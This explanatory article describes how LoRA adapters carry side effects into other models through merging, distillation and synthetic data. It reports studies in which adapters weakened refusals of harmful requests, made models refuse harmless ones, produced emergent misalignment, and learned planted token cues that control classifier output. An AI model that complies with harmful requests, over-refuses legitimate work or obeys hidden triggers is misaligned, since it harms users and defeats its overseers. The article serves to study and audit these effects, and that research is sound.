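# How Behaviour Carried by LoRA Adapters Passes to Other Models Through Merging, Distillation and Synthetic Data

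## LoRA adapters, merging and distillation: the basics

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of weights that changes how a large language model behaves without changing the model's own weights. People train an adapter for a purpose, such as solving maths problems, and store it as a separate file that others can download and combine with the model. Training usually changes more than the trainer intended. An adapter can also carry a tone of voice, a different readiness to refuse requests, or a bad habit from its training data. Any of these can spread to other models when people merge the adapter into a model, train another model to imitate the merged one, or use the merged model's output as training data.

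Suppose a team is building a homework helper from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. The team downloads an adapter for grade-school maths from a public hub and merges it into the model. The model's maths scores go up, but some weeks later a tester notices that it answers harmful requests that the original refused.

The homework team is invented, but Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in *SafeMERGE*. They trained a LoRA adapter for the same model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.8% to 78.24%. On DirectHarm, a collection of harmful requests, the share of answers that an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. General test scores hardly changed. IFEval, which measures instruction following, fell from 78.3 to 78.1, and MMLU, a broad knowledge test,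 fell from 63.1 to 62.8. A team that checked only GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU would have missed the rise in unsafe answers. An adapter for biomedical questions also raised the unsafe share, to 23.5%. Unlike the homework team, Djuhera and colleagues made their own adapters. They also counted unsafe answers, which is close to counting missing refusals but not the same. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse fine-tuned models from public hubs without repeating the original safety training, so the homework team's situation is an ordinary one.

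### Fine-tuning and the LoRA update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the common form, the dataset pairs prompts with the responses the trainer wants. For a prompt x and a response y, training adjusts the weights to raise the sum over positions t of log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), so each token of the response becomes more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it.

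Full fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves a complete new copy of the model for each task. With GPT-3, at 175 billion weights, each copy takes 350 GB. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. They guessed that the change a task requires is much simpler than the matrices it changes, and that a product of two thin matrices could therefore express it. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns only an addition to it:

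W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ turns k inputs into d outputs, it has d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀. The rank r is the number of independent directions the adapter can change in that matrix. The constant α scales the update. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the base model, whose weights stay frozen.

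A LoRA adapter holds far fewer numbers than the matrix it modifies. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count for one matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, while its adapter at rank 16 holds 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. In a model with 32 layers and four such matrices in each, the whole adapter holds 128 × 131,072 numbers, the same as one of the original matrices. Rank 16 is a realistic choice, since *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for auditing and repairing lost safety behaviour, uses it with α = 32 on the four attention matrices of each layer, making the factor α/r equal to 2.

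LoRA adapters are practical to share because their files are small. Hu and colleagues got the GPT-3 adapter file down to 35 MB by using rank 4 and adapting only two of the attention matrices. At that size, the base model and adapters for a hundred tasks take up about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies of the model.

The formula does not separate the intended skill from other learned behaviour. Training reinforces any change that makes the example responses more probable, including changes to length and tone, and stores all of these changes in the same two matrices. A user who downloads an adapter for its maths skill therefore gets the other changes too.

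### Three routes to another model

Merging combines weights without further training. In the simplest case, someone computes W₀ + (α/r)BA once and saves the result as an ordinary model. The merged model receives everything the weight update encodes, including anything unwanted. Anyone who still has the adapter file can subtract the update again, but this is impossible with only the merged model. Methods for merging several adapters differ in how they scale, trim or average the updates, and *Compress then Merge* (2026) warns that combining several adapters makes it harder to trace a behaviour to its data or to the adapter's provider. The update can only be added to weights of the same shape. The receiving model should also be the base model the adapter was trained on, because the update is a correction to that model's weights and means little when added to others.

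Merging an adapter into its own base model changes the model's behaviour slightly in practice, although adding the two sets of weights in advance is mathematically the same as adding their effects while the model runs. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and separate versions of the same LoRA adapters across 51 trained checkpoints. The two versions gave the same test answers 92.4% to 99.1% of the time, and only three checkpoints met the standard set beforehand, which required 99% agreement and near-identical headline rates. The likely cause is rounding, because the merged weights were in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits, and a small update spread over many weights can be rounded away. Most of the measured rates shifted slightly, but the effect of one training method was visibly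 weaker after merging.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, either from the teacher's output probabilities or from text the teacher wrote. This requires neither access to the student's original training nor adding weights together. When learning from probabilities, the student sees the teacher's whole distribution at each position, and training shrinks the gap between the two models' distributions. The gap is usually measured as the sum over all tokens v of p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. Probabilities carry much more information than text. For example, if an adapter raises the teacher's probability of opening a reply with "Sorry" from 2% to 10%, nine replies in ten still open some other way. A small sample of text may contain no trace of the change, but the probabilities show it at every prompt. The student can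 differ from the teacher in size and design, though in the usual form of this method they must share a token vocabulary so that their distributions line up. When learning from text, the student is trained by supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's replies, which works with any model.

Synthetic data means training examples that a model wrote, so text distillation uses it by definition. In practice, the two differ in purpose. In distillation, a developer picks a teacher and wants the student to resemble it. A synthetic dataset may consist of exam questions or paraphrases, and it may be filtered and mixed with other sources before reaching developers who never learn which model, let alone which adapter, produced it. Only text passes between the models, and the model trained on it need not share a base model with the one that wrote it. Subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's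 trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, may be an exception that does require a shared base model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this third route in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They prompted a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. After discarding any output that was not properly formatted numbers, they used LoRA to fine-tune a student on 10,000 examples and asked it for its favourite animal. The teacher's trait came from its prompt, not from a LoRA adapter. This arrangement is common in research on inherited behaviour, so many results concern what a LoRA student can absorb rather than what a LoRA teacher passes on.

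### Four kinds of inherited behaviour

A trait is a measurable behavioural tendency, distinct from skill at the intended task. Style is the most visible trait. For example, an adapter trained on terse customer-service replies will probably make a model terse elsewhere too. Style is present in every sentence the model writes, so merging, distillation and synthetic data each have plenty of material to carry it.

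A refusal shift is an increase or decrease in how often a model declines requests compared with its base model. The GSM8K adapters above made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse less often. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) also trained this model on GSM8K with LoRA, and afterwards it refused 61% to 66% of the prompts in three collections of harmful requests. They don't list the original model's score alongside these figures, so the size of the drop is unclear, and the *SafeMERGE* comparison is better evidence.

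The opposite shift can be just as large. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) includes a baseline in which LoRA adapters were trained only on refusals, about 700 examples at a time, and merged before testing. Across 30 combinations of model and topic, the merged models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. A single "safety score" would have rated these models highly despite the harmless prompts they refused, so *SafeTune* reports the two refusal rates separately.

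The subject matter of the fine-tuning data also doesn't show whether a model will become safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found UltraMedical consistently safer, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe. These results concern fine-tuned models in general, not LoRA in particular. Merging can also weaken safety behaviour. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) cautions that this can happen when a refusal adapter is combined with skill adapters.

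A shortcut is a rule that scores well on the training data by using a cue unrelated to the real task. If every urgent complaint in a training set happens to contain an exclamation mark, a model can learn to sort complaints by punctuation. An accuracy test drawn from the same data will not reveal this, because its urgent complaints also contain exclamation marks. The 51-checkpoint comparison measured a similar behaviour, cue following, in which a hint in the prompt makes the model abandon an answer it otherwise gets right. Shortcuts are harder to track than style because they don't show in the model's output until the cue appears. A teacher's text may pass on a shortcut only if the prompts contain the cue.

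Dependence on the base model is more a condition on the other behaviours in this list than a behaviour itself. An adapter's weights are meaningful only in relation to the base weights they were trained to correct. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter on LLaMA3.1-8B, updated the base model with further training, and attached the old adapter to the new version. The adapter did worse than it had on the original base, but still better than no adapter.

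Such mismatches are easy to make by accident, since two versions of a model often have matrices of the same shape and the software loads the file without an error. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) sampled 80 public LoRA adapters and checked whether the declared base model exactly matched the one under test and whether the update was large enough to have any effect. Six adapters passed both checks. Among the adapters that would load, 66% had a base-model mismatch. Many of these presumably work well on the model they were made for, but strange behaviour after a merge may come from a mismatch rather than from anything the adapter learned. Distillation and synthetic data avoid this problem because the student learns from outputs that the adapter and its base produced together.

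### The retained fraction

To compare how much of a trait survives different routes, it helps to have one number. The retained fraction is the receiving model's rise in a trait above its own starting level, divided by the source model's rise above its reference level:

retained fraction = (receiver after − receiver before) / (source − source's reference)

The source's reference level is the score it would have without the trait, normally the score of its base model with no adapter. In an invented example, an adapter makes a model end 90% of its replies with a question, while its base model does so 5% of the time. A student that also starts at 5% trains on the adapted model's replies and ends at 39%. The student rose by 34 points and the source by 85, so the retained fraction is 34/85 = 0.4. Dividing 39 by 90 would give 0.43, because it would count the student's original 5% as inherited. A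 value of 0 means that nothing passed on, 1 means that the receiver's score moved as far as the source's, and a negative value means that it moved in the opposite direction. The same ratio works for a trait that falls, such as a refusal rate, because both differences are then negative.

The retained fraction is only as reliable as the four rates used to calculate it, and it can mislead in several ways. Because rates cannot exceed 100%, a student that starts high has little room to rise. If the student had started at 70% and risen to 90%, matching the source exactly, its retained fraction would be 20/85, or 0.24, which looks like weak inheritance. The source's reference level also matters. If the source's base model had already ended 30% of its replies with a question, the original student's 34-point rise would count as 0.57 of the source's 60-point rise.

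The retained fraction is unstable when the adapter's effect is small. On HexPhi, a second collection of harmful requests, the GSM8K adapter of Djuhera and colleagues raised the rate of unsafe answers from 7.9% to 14.7%, a gap of 6.8 points. A receiver that gained 3 points would have a retained fraction of 0.44, but an error of up to 2 points in measuring that gain could move the fraction as low as 0.15 or as high as 0.74. In such cases the raw rates are more informative than the ratio.

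Studies also differ in how they judge whether an answer is harmful. *SafeMERGE* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of DirectHarm requests after LoRA training on GSM8K, whereas Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report a 34% success rate for attacks from the same collection. Different training recipes may explain some of the gap. But Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's success and refusal rates add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that they counted every reply except a refusal as harmful, while the classifier in *SafeMERGE* could label a vague or useless answer safe. A fraction whose numerator and denominator come from different judges is therefore meaningless.

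The measured strength of a trait can vary with the prompt, even when the judge and the model stay the same. Nief and colleagues found that the untrained model named "wolf" as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. One of their students, at rank 32, did so 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) used in its training. The same student scored 12.9% with an empty system prompt and 19.9% with one that called the model ChatGPT. Against the 8.9% baseline, those are rises of 41.5, 4 and 11 points. The 11-point rise may not be inheritance at all. Students trained with the same original prompt scored between 15.5% and 19.9% under the ChatGPT wording at every rank from 2 to 256, so the untrained model may well favour wolves more under that wording too. The baseline has to be measured with the same prompt as the student's score.

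## What an adapter learns besides its task

Training on a narrow task changes behaviour far from that task because the loss measures only the fit to the training examples. The homework team's adapter learned from worked maths solutions, so the loss didn't penalise changes in how the model answers a request for a poem or for help with a burglary. Suppose all the solutions are short. An update that makes the model terse everywhere fits this data as well as one that makes it terse only on maths problems. It is also easier to learn, because it doesn't require distinguishing maths from other subjects.

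Most of the studies in this section trained LoRA adapters and tested them on the same base models they were trained on. These studies show what behaviour a source model can carry before merging or distillation.

### One push for every input

The algebra of LoRA favours broad changes. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. If z is the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the model, the adapter adds

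(α/r)BAz = α(a·z)b

A rank-one adapter adds the vector (a·z)b to a layer's output, where z is the layer's input and a and b are learned vectors. Because a·z is a single number, the input changes only the size and sign of the added vector, which always lies along b. To have little effect on unrelated text, the adapter needs an a for which a·z is close to zero on that text, and training doesn't favour such an a unless the data includes such text. Higher-rank adapters can add vectors in more directions, but they have the same problem.

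*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compares the vectors that LoRA adapters added while the model read two passages, one from the training set and one describing the Battle of Trafalgar. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Taking 20 tokens from each passage gave 780 pairs of vectors, and almost all had a similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapters therefore added vectors along nearly the same line even on text unrelated to their training.

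*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) studied the same question in rank-8 adapters on 18 language models. It split the change an adapter makes into a shared part (the average over many prompts) and an input-specific part (the remainder). On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the change for a single prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the shared part. An adapter with random weights scored 0.84, so the 0.91 is not conclusive. Prompts from the same task have similar representations inside the model, so almost any update changes them in a similar way.

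Their editing experiments are better evidence. When they replaced each adapter's output with only its shared part, the models kept 85% of the adapters' accuracy gain. They then trained one constant vector per layer, which works like a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour). Mean accuracy was 74.6% with these vectors, 74.5% with rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% for the base models. Constant vectors were enough because the base model already had most of the ability. The shared part kept less of the gain (74%) when the adapter had to learn an arbitrary rule, such as a letter cipher.

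The effect of a constant push depends on the text the model is processing, because later layers combine the two. The same adapter can therefore make one kind of answer shorter and another more compliant. Gröger and colleagues averaged over prompts from one task at a time, so their results don't show how an adapter affects answers on other subjects. The Trafalgar comparison does, but it used only one unrelated passage.

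### Style and personality

Some researchers deliberately train adapters to produce a broad change. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trained LoRA adapters for six models with 4 to 32 billion weights to raise or lower five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Each adapter began with a short description of a character who was, for example, high in extraversion and unremarkable in the other four traits. A teacher model wrote two replies to each prompt, one that suited the character and one that didn't. The adapter learned to favour the suitable reply through direct preference optimisation, a training method that raises the probability of one reply relative to another. It was then fine-tuned on text in which the model reflected on itself and held conversations with itself. The teacher was an ordinary model following instructions, so only the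 student used LoRA.

Each of the ten adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its intended trait more than any other, according to a language model that scored the replies, but the other traits changed too. Multiplying an adapter's update by a larger number generally strengthened its trait, and moderate multipliers largely preserved scores on capability tests.

The researchers also trained a control adapter with the same recipe and a description that specified no change in any of the five traits. In one test, this adapter still changed how often the model apologised when a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake. The shift was almost as large as the one produced by the adapter for high agreeableness. Part of what looks like a personality effect can therefore come from the training recipe, and comparing an adapter only with the untouched base model would not reveal this.

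Personality in weight space, an unsigned project, reports messier results on its *Behaviour* page. The project trained 134 trait adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, extracted the main directions in which they differed, and added these to the base model one at a time. A language model then scored the answers to 24 prompts on five scales. Most directions moved scores on their own scale, but one moved scores on all five. The evidence is weak because the length limit cut off about 59% of the answers mid-sentence, and the judge model's reliability limited what the scores could show.

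The project's *Post draft* (2026) attributes one common side effect to the second stage of training, which gave every adapter the same extra direction. This direction accounted for 15% of the adapter's squared norm, a measure of the total size of its update, and turned advice addressed to the user into first-person speech by the character. Someone who trained only one of these adapters could easily mistake this way of speaking for part of the trait.

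### Refusals

Personality adapters also change how often a model refuses. In *Persona Cartography*, the adapter for low agreeableness made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with more harmful requests, perhaps because the description of agreeableness included altruism as well as compliance. The adapter for high agreeableness made the model harder to talk into harmful answers, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

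Ordinary task data can also make a model refuse less. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning chat models on harmless instruction data weakened their safety behaviour. A likely reason is that every example shows the model starting to help, with no refusals, so a general tendency to start helping fits the data perfectly. The rise in unsafe answers after LoRA training on GSM8K, described earlier, shows that LoRA does not prevent the problem.

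The same explanation applies to the opposite failure. The adapters trained only on refusals also made models refuse harmless prompts, because their training data contained no examples of harmless requests being answered. Training on both refusals and helpful answers would at least reward the adapter for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, though it might learn an easier cue instead of the intended distinction.

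### Shortcuts from a few stray tokens

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, tested how little it takes for an adapter to learn the wrong cue. They inserted irrelevant tokens, such as dates, country names or HTML tags, into the training texts of one class in a classification dataset. For example, only the positive film reviews might have a random date in the middle of a sentence. The models had 22 million to 24 billion weights, and most of the adapters had ranks of 1, 16, 32 or 64.

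A one-token cue was enough to control the model's answer. A model trained without the cue assigned 14,003 of 25,000 test texts to class 0 and 10,997 to class 1. A model trained at rank 64 with a date marking class 0 assigned 24,686 to class 0 when every test text contained a date. When the date marked class 1 in training, the model assigned 24,488 to class 1. These conditions were extreme, because every training text in the marked class contained the cue, but the results show that an adapter can learn to ignore the rest of the text almost completely.

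To study rank, the researchers put the cue in half the texts of one class. They then compared accuracy on clean test texts with accuracy on texts where the cue appeared in its usual class. The difference, in percentage points, measures the model's gain from the cue. "Heavy" injection adds tokens equal to 10% of a text's length, and "light" injection adds a single token. The results below are for two small models from Snowflake's Arctic family on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews.

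| Model and cue | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-xs, heavy, 500 training steps | 20.14 | 8.26 | 7.71 | 6.97 |
| Arctic-xs, heavy, 5,000 steps | 6.95 | 5.07 | 4.72 | 4.26 |
| Arctic-xs, heavy, 30,000 steps | 5.27 | 4.46 | 4.50 | 4.34 |
| Arctic-l, light, country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| Arctic-l, light, HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Arctic-l, light, date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |

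Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher rank increases reliance on a light cue and reduces reliance on a heavy one. Mateos Salles repeats this conclusion in a thesis on the same method and extends the work to images. The evidence for the conclusion is mixed. With a single date as the cue, the gap on Arctic-l shrank slightly as rank rose. With heavy injection, the gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, and larger in the other seven.

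Training time explains much of the most dramatic result. After 500 steps, the rank-1 adapter on Arctic-xs had a gap 13 points wider than the rank-64 adapter's. After 30,000 steps, the difference was less than one point. The rank-1 adapter may have learned the obvious cue first and needed longer to learn the task. In some other cases, a rank-1 adapter had no gap, possibly because it had learned neither the cue nor the task.

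Small gaps are also hard to interpret. Llama-3-8B gained less than one point from the heavy cue on IMDB, but a model that already classifies nearly every review correctly has little room to improve. It might still follow a cue that pointed to the wrong class. Size alone did not prevent large gaps, since a Mistral model with 24 billion weights had a gap of 12.3 points.

The problem also occurs with full fine-tuning, which produced gaps of 1.46 to 14.79 points on IMDB in the same paper. The largest gap was for OpenELM-3B, whose LoRA adapters had gaps of 1.19 to 8.64 points on that dataset under heavy injection.

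Having other language models paraphrase the training texts reduced the manipulation's success rate from 50.1% to 18.8%. The paraphrases tended to drop HTML tags but keep dates and country names, which can look like meaningful content. All these experiments used classification, so they don't show how strongly such a cue would affect a model that writes long answers.

### Where the behaviour sits in the weights

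A very small update can change a model's behaviour broadly. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it with rank-1 adapters on only 9 layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that small adapters can also produce other behaviours. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix in one layer worked about as well as rank-32 adapters throughout the model for risky economic choices and insecure code. It did slightly worse in a game that involves getting another player to say a particular word. The small adapter's reported score comes from whichever layer worked best, which somewhat favours it in the comparison. The personality adapters also kept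 most of their effect when reduced from rank 64 to rank 1.

Other work looks for traces of training in the weight matrices themselves, using their singular directions. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix W into a sum of rank-1 pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. Pieces with large singular values have the most influence on what the matrix does.

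*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared these directions before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the strongest existing directions, while LoRA often added strong directions that resembled none of the originals, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold.

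Intruders appeared among the ten strongest directions of LLaMA2-7B's matrices at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2048 adapter trained on maths had none, and fully fine-tuned models almost never had any. The result therefore depends on low rank and not only on the use of an adapter. It also depends on the scaling constant α. With α fixed at 8, even high-rank adapters produced intruders, while setting α to twice the rank produced fewer.

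An intruder dimension can consist entirely of directions the original matrix already had. If a matrix has 4,096 perpendicular singular directions, an equal mixture of all of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each one, so it would count as an intruder.

Models with more intruders had forgotten more of what they learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. In RoBERTa, a small language model, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.971, where 1 would mean exactly the same ordering. Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether intruders cause this forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix. In LLaMA2-7B with a rank-256 maths adapter, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions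 of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit did not come simply from weakening the matrix.

LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most comparisons. The advantage disappeared at high learning rates, and also when a model learned six tasks in a row, with each adapter merged into it before training on the next task. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning.

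*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) studies what adapters learn by applying sparse autoencoders to the model's activations. These autoencoders break the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Features learned from the adapters' changes aligned weakly with the base model's features at every rank tested. An auditor who looks only for the base model's known features could therefore miss part of what an adapter does.

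This can be true even though Gröger and colleagues found that a constant push mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. An adapter may push in an unfamiliar direction and still trigger familiar computation in later layers.

### Separating a trait from a skill

A trait can fit into a rank-1 update, but deleting its direction spares the adapter's intended skill only if the skill uses a different direction. A rank-1 adapter on a single matrix has only one output direction, so a skill and a trait learned by that adapter must share it. Deleting that direction removes the skill along with the trait, and halving it weakens both. A higher rank leaves room for the two to use separate directions, but training does not specifically encourage this.

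When Gröger and colleagues removed the shared part, the constant push, adapters kept 61% of their gain on reasoning and knowledge tasks but only 33% of their gain on traits, such as answering in a particular language or persona. Traits therefore seem to depend on the shared part more than skills do, and subtracting it might weaken an unwanted trait more than a wanted skill. However, each adapter had learned only one task or one trait, not both. The shared part alone preserved 85% of the task gain, so removing it also removes something the skill uses.

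Shrinking intruder dimensions is a more encouraging repair, because it reduced forgetting and barely affected task performance. But forgetting was measured by how well the model predicted ordinary text. None of the tests counted refusals or scored personality, and a change in refusals may lie in directions that are not intruders. A direct test needs an adapter with a known skill and a known fault. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses such a design, in which training on corrupted reasoning puts useful and harmful effects into the same update. Compressing the adapter then makes it possible to test which parts each behaviour needs.

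### Predicting side effects from the training data

Users who cannot reliably remove an adapter's side effects would at least like to predict them from the description of its training data. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* that such predictions often fail. They trained rank-64 LoRA adapters for the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on separate datasets for maths, coding, language inference, sentiment and toxicity, then tested every adapter on every task.

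Similarity in subject matter was a poor predictor of how much an adapter would help on another task. The base model scored 9.78% on GSM8K. An adapter trained on Goat, a dataset of arithmetic problems, raised the score to 13.42%, while one trained on code raised it to 19.18%. A maths adapter, however, lowered the coding score from 21.55% to 20.50%. Krishna and colleagues suggest that output length explains the pattern. The code dataset has long answers like those in GSM8K, whereas Goat's are short, and an adapter tends to produce answers of the length it was trained on, even on new tasks.

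Sentiment tasks gave even stranger results. The base model correctly classified 63.55% of product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop. Training on Amazon reviews, which seem almost identical, cut this to 39.95%, while training on toxicity detection raised it to 83.90%. An adapter for language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, reduced it to 5.85%. This is far worse than guessing, so the adapter probably pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer.

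The proportion of each label in the training data also mattered. About 20% of the Flipkart training reviews were negative. Raising this to 50% produced an adapter that labelled too many IMDB film reviews negative and scored 57.80% on them, compared with 77.15% for the adapter trained on the original mix. The researchers suspect that the adapter used length as a shortcut, because negative reviews on Flipkart tend to be longer than positive ones, and IMDB reviews don't differ in this way.

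Balancing the labels may have helped with toxicity detection, where the balanced adapter scored 50.05%. But the paper gives the original adapter's score as 39.10% in one table and 49.10% in another, so the improvement could be about 11 points or about one.

Krishna and colleagues also conclude that the quality of the source data often doesn't explain an adapter's effects on other tasks. Their results show that the length of a dataset's answers and the balance of its labels can be more informative about these effects than its name and subject, but people who share adapters may not think to report these details. The results come from one small model and measure accuracy, so they can't show whether effects on refusals or personality are equally hard to predict.

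## Moving an adapter to a base model it was not trained on

The side effects described so far appeared on the adapters' original base models. People often apply adapters to other base models, for example when a developer releases a new version of the base or when a user merges a downloaded adapter into whichever copy of the model they have. The adapter's effect can then change, even though its file stays the same.

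Every transfer study in this section used LoRA or a close variant of it on both the source and the receiving model. Most of the studies tested skill at the intended task, so they provide much more evidence about how well an adapter's learning survives a move in general than about particular traits.

### Merging into the original base

In exact arithmetic, merging an adapter into the base model it was trained on does not change the model's outputs. Let s be the scaling factor α/r and x a layer's input. The layer outputs W₀x + sBAx when the adapter is kept separate and (W₀ + sBA)x after merging. These are the same vector, so every trait has a retained fraction of 1.

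Computers round their numbers, however. The bf16 format keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 1/64 and 1/32 it can only store multiples of 1/8192, which are about 0.00012 apart. Suppose a weight is 164/8192, or about 0.02002, and the adapter adds 0.00005. The sum is closer to the old weight than to the next multiple, so it rounds back to the old weight and this part of the update is lost. An addition of 0.00007 would round up to a full step of 0.00012. The steps are finer nearer to zero, so an update too small to change this weight can still change one closer to zero.

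A separate adapter avoids most of this loss because the computer sums its effects across all the inputs before adding them to the base model's output. If 4,096 weights each change by 0.00005 and all the inputs equal 1, the output changes by about 0.2. After merging, the output might not change at all. Traits that depend on tiny changes to many weights are the most vulnerable.

### Adapters trained on a quantised base

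Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values. In the simplest scheme, the software chooses a step size for a block of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of that step. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.034 becomes 0.03. A model with eight billion weights takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits. QLoRA, a popular training method, freezes the base model in 4-bit form and trains a LoRA adapter on top of it.

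A mismatch arises when someone later merges that adapter into the full-precision base. Let Q(W₀) be the quantised matrix and E = W₀ − Q(W₀) the rounding error. The adapter learned to work with Q(W₀), but the merged matrix is

W₀ + sBA = Q(W₀) + sBA + E

Every merged matrix therefore differs by E from the one used in training. The adapter may also have learned to cancel part of this error. Suppose sBA = T + C, where T is the change needed for the task and C approximates E. Adding C to the quantised base brings Q(W₀) closer to the original weights. The full-precision base already has those weights, so adding C introduces an error. A low-rank update can correct only a little of E, since the rounding errors of different weights have little in common. The full-precision base is also usually the better model, so the merged model may perform better or worse than the one the trainer tested.

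Quantising after a merge causes a different problem, because rounding can erase or enlarge the adapter's update to a weight. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.01, an update of 0.002 has no effect on a weight of 0.031, which rounds to 0.03 either way. The same update changes the rounded value of a 0.034 weight from 0.03 to 0.04, which is five times the intended change.

In a small check with milder rounding, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026, *Heirloom*) trained personal LoRA adapters on 16-bit base models, then ran 24 of the adapted models on phones that stored most of the base weights in 8 bits. The probabilities the models gave to the possible answers hardly changed. For each model, the mean divergence between the two versions, using the p log(p/q) formula given earlier, was at most 0.0022. But an 8-bit code has 256 values, compared with 16 for a 4-bit code, and the adapters stayed separate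 from their bases, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone merges an adapter trained on a 4-bit base.

### What an adapter depends on in its base

A quantised base is still nearly the same model, but a new version of the base model can differ in its layers, vocabulary and chat format, and in the features it computes.

Differences in shape are the easiest to notice, because the adapter may not load. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor Qwen3.5-2B has 24. Of those 24, 18 use a different kind of attention that lacks the matrices an old adapter would modify. Phi-4-mini has the same number of layers as Phi-3.5-mini, and the same width, but only some of its matrices have the same shape. Chen and colleagues copied just the compatible pieces of personal film-tagging adapters to the new Phi model. This changed 107 of 2,555 predictions and raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

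Qwen's vocabulary grew from 151,936 tokens to 248,320, and the token IDs changed. Most LoRA adapters don't store token IDs, but the change affects them indirectly because their inputs come from earlier layers that process the tokens. If the new model splits a word differently, the relevant features can appear at different token positions.

A change in chat format is easier to overlook, because the software will still load the adapter without an error. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and an adapter learns its behaviour in the presence of those tokens. A new version of the base model may use different tokens or a different default system prompt. Nief and colleagues' student model lost most of its preference for wolves under an empty system prompt, which suggests that such changes could considerably weaken an adapter's behaviour.

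The dependence on features remains even if everything else matches. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, point out that an adapter's effect is a function of the activations it receives, which come from the base. Suppose the new base has the matrix W₀′ and turns the same text into x′ = x + δ. The layer's output is then

W₀′x′ + sBAx′ = W₀′x′ + sBAx + sBAδ

Without the adapter, the new base would produce W₀′x′. The term sBAx is the correction the adapter learned. The term sBAδ is a side effect of the changed features and can cancel or reverse that correction.

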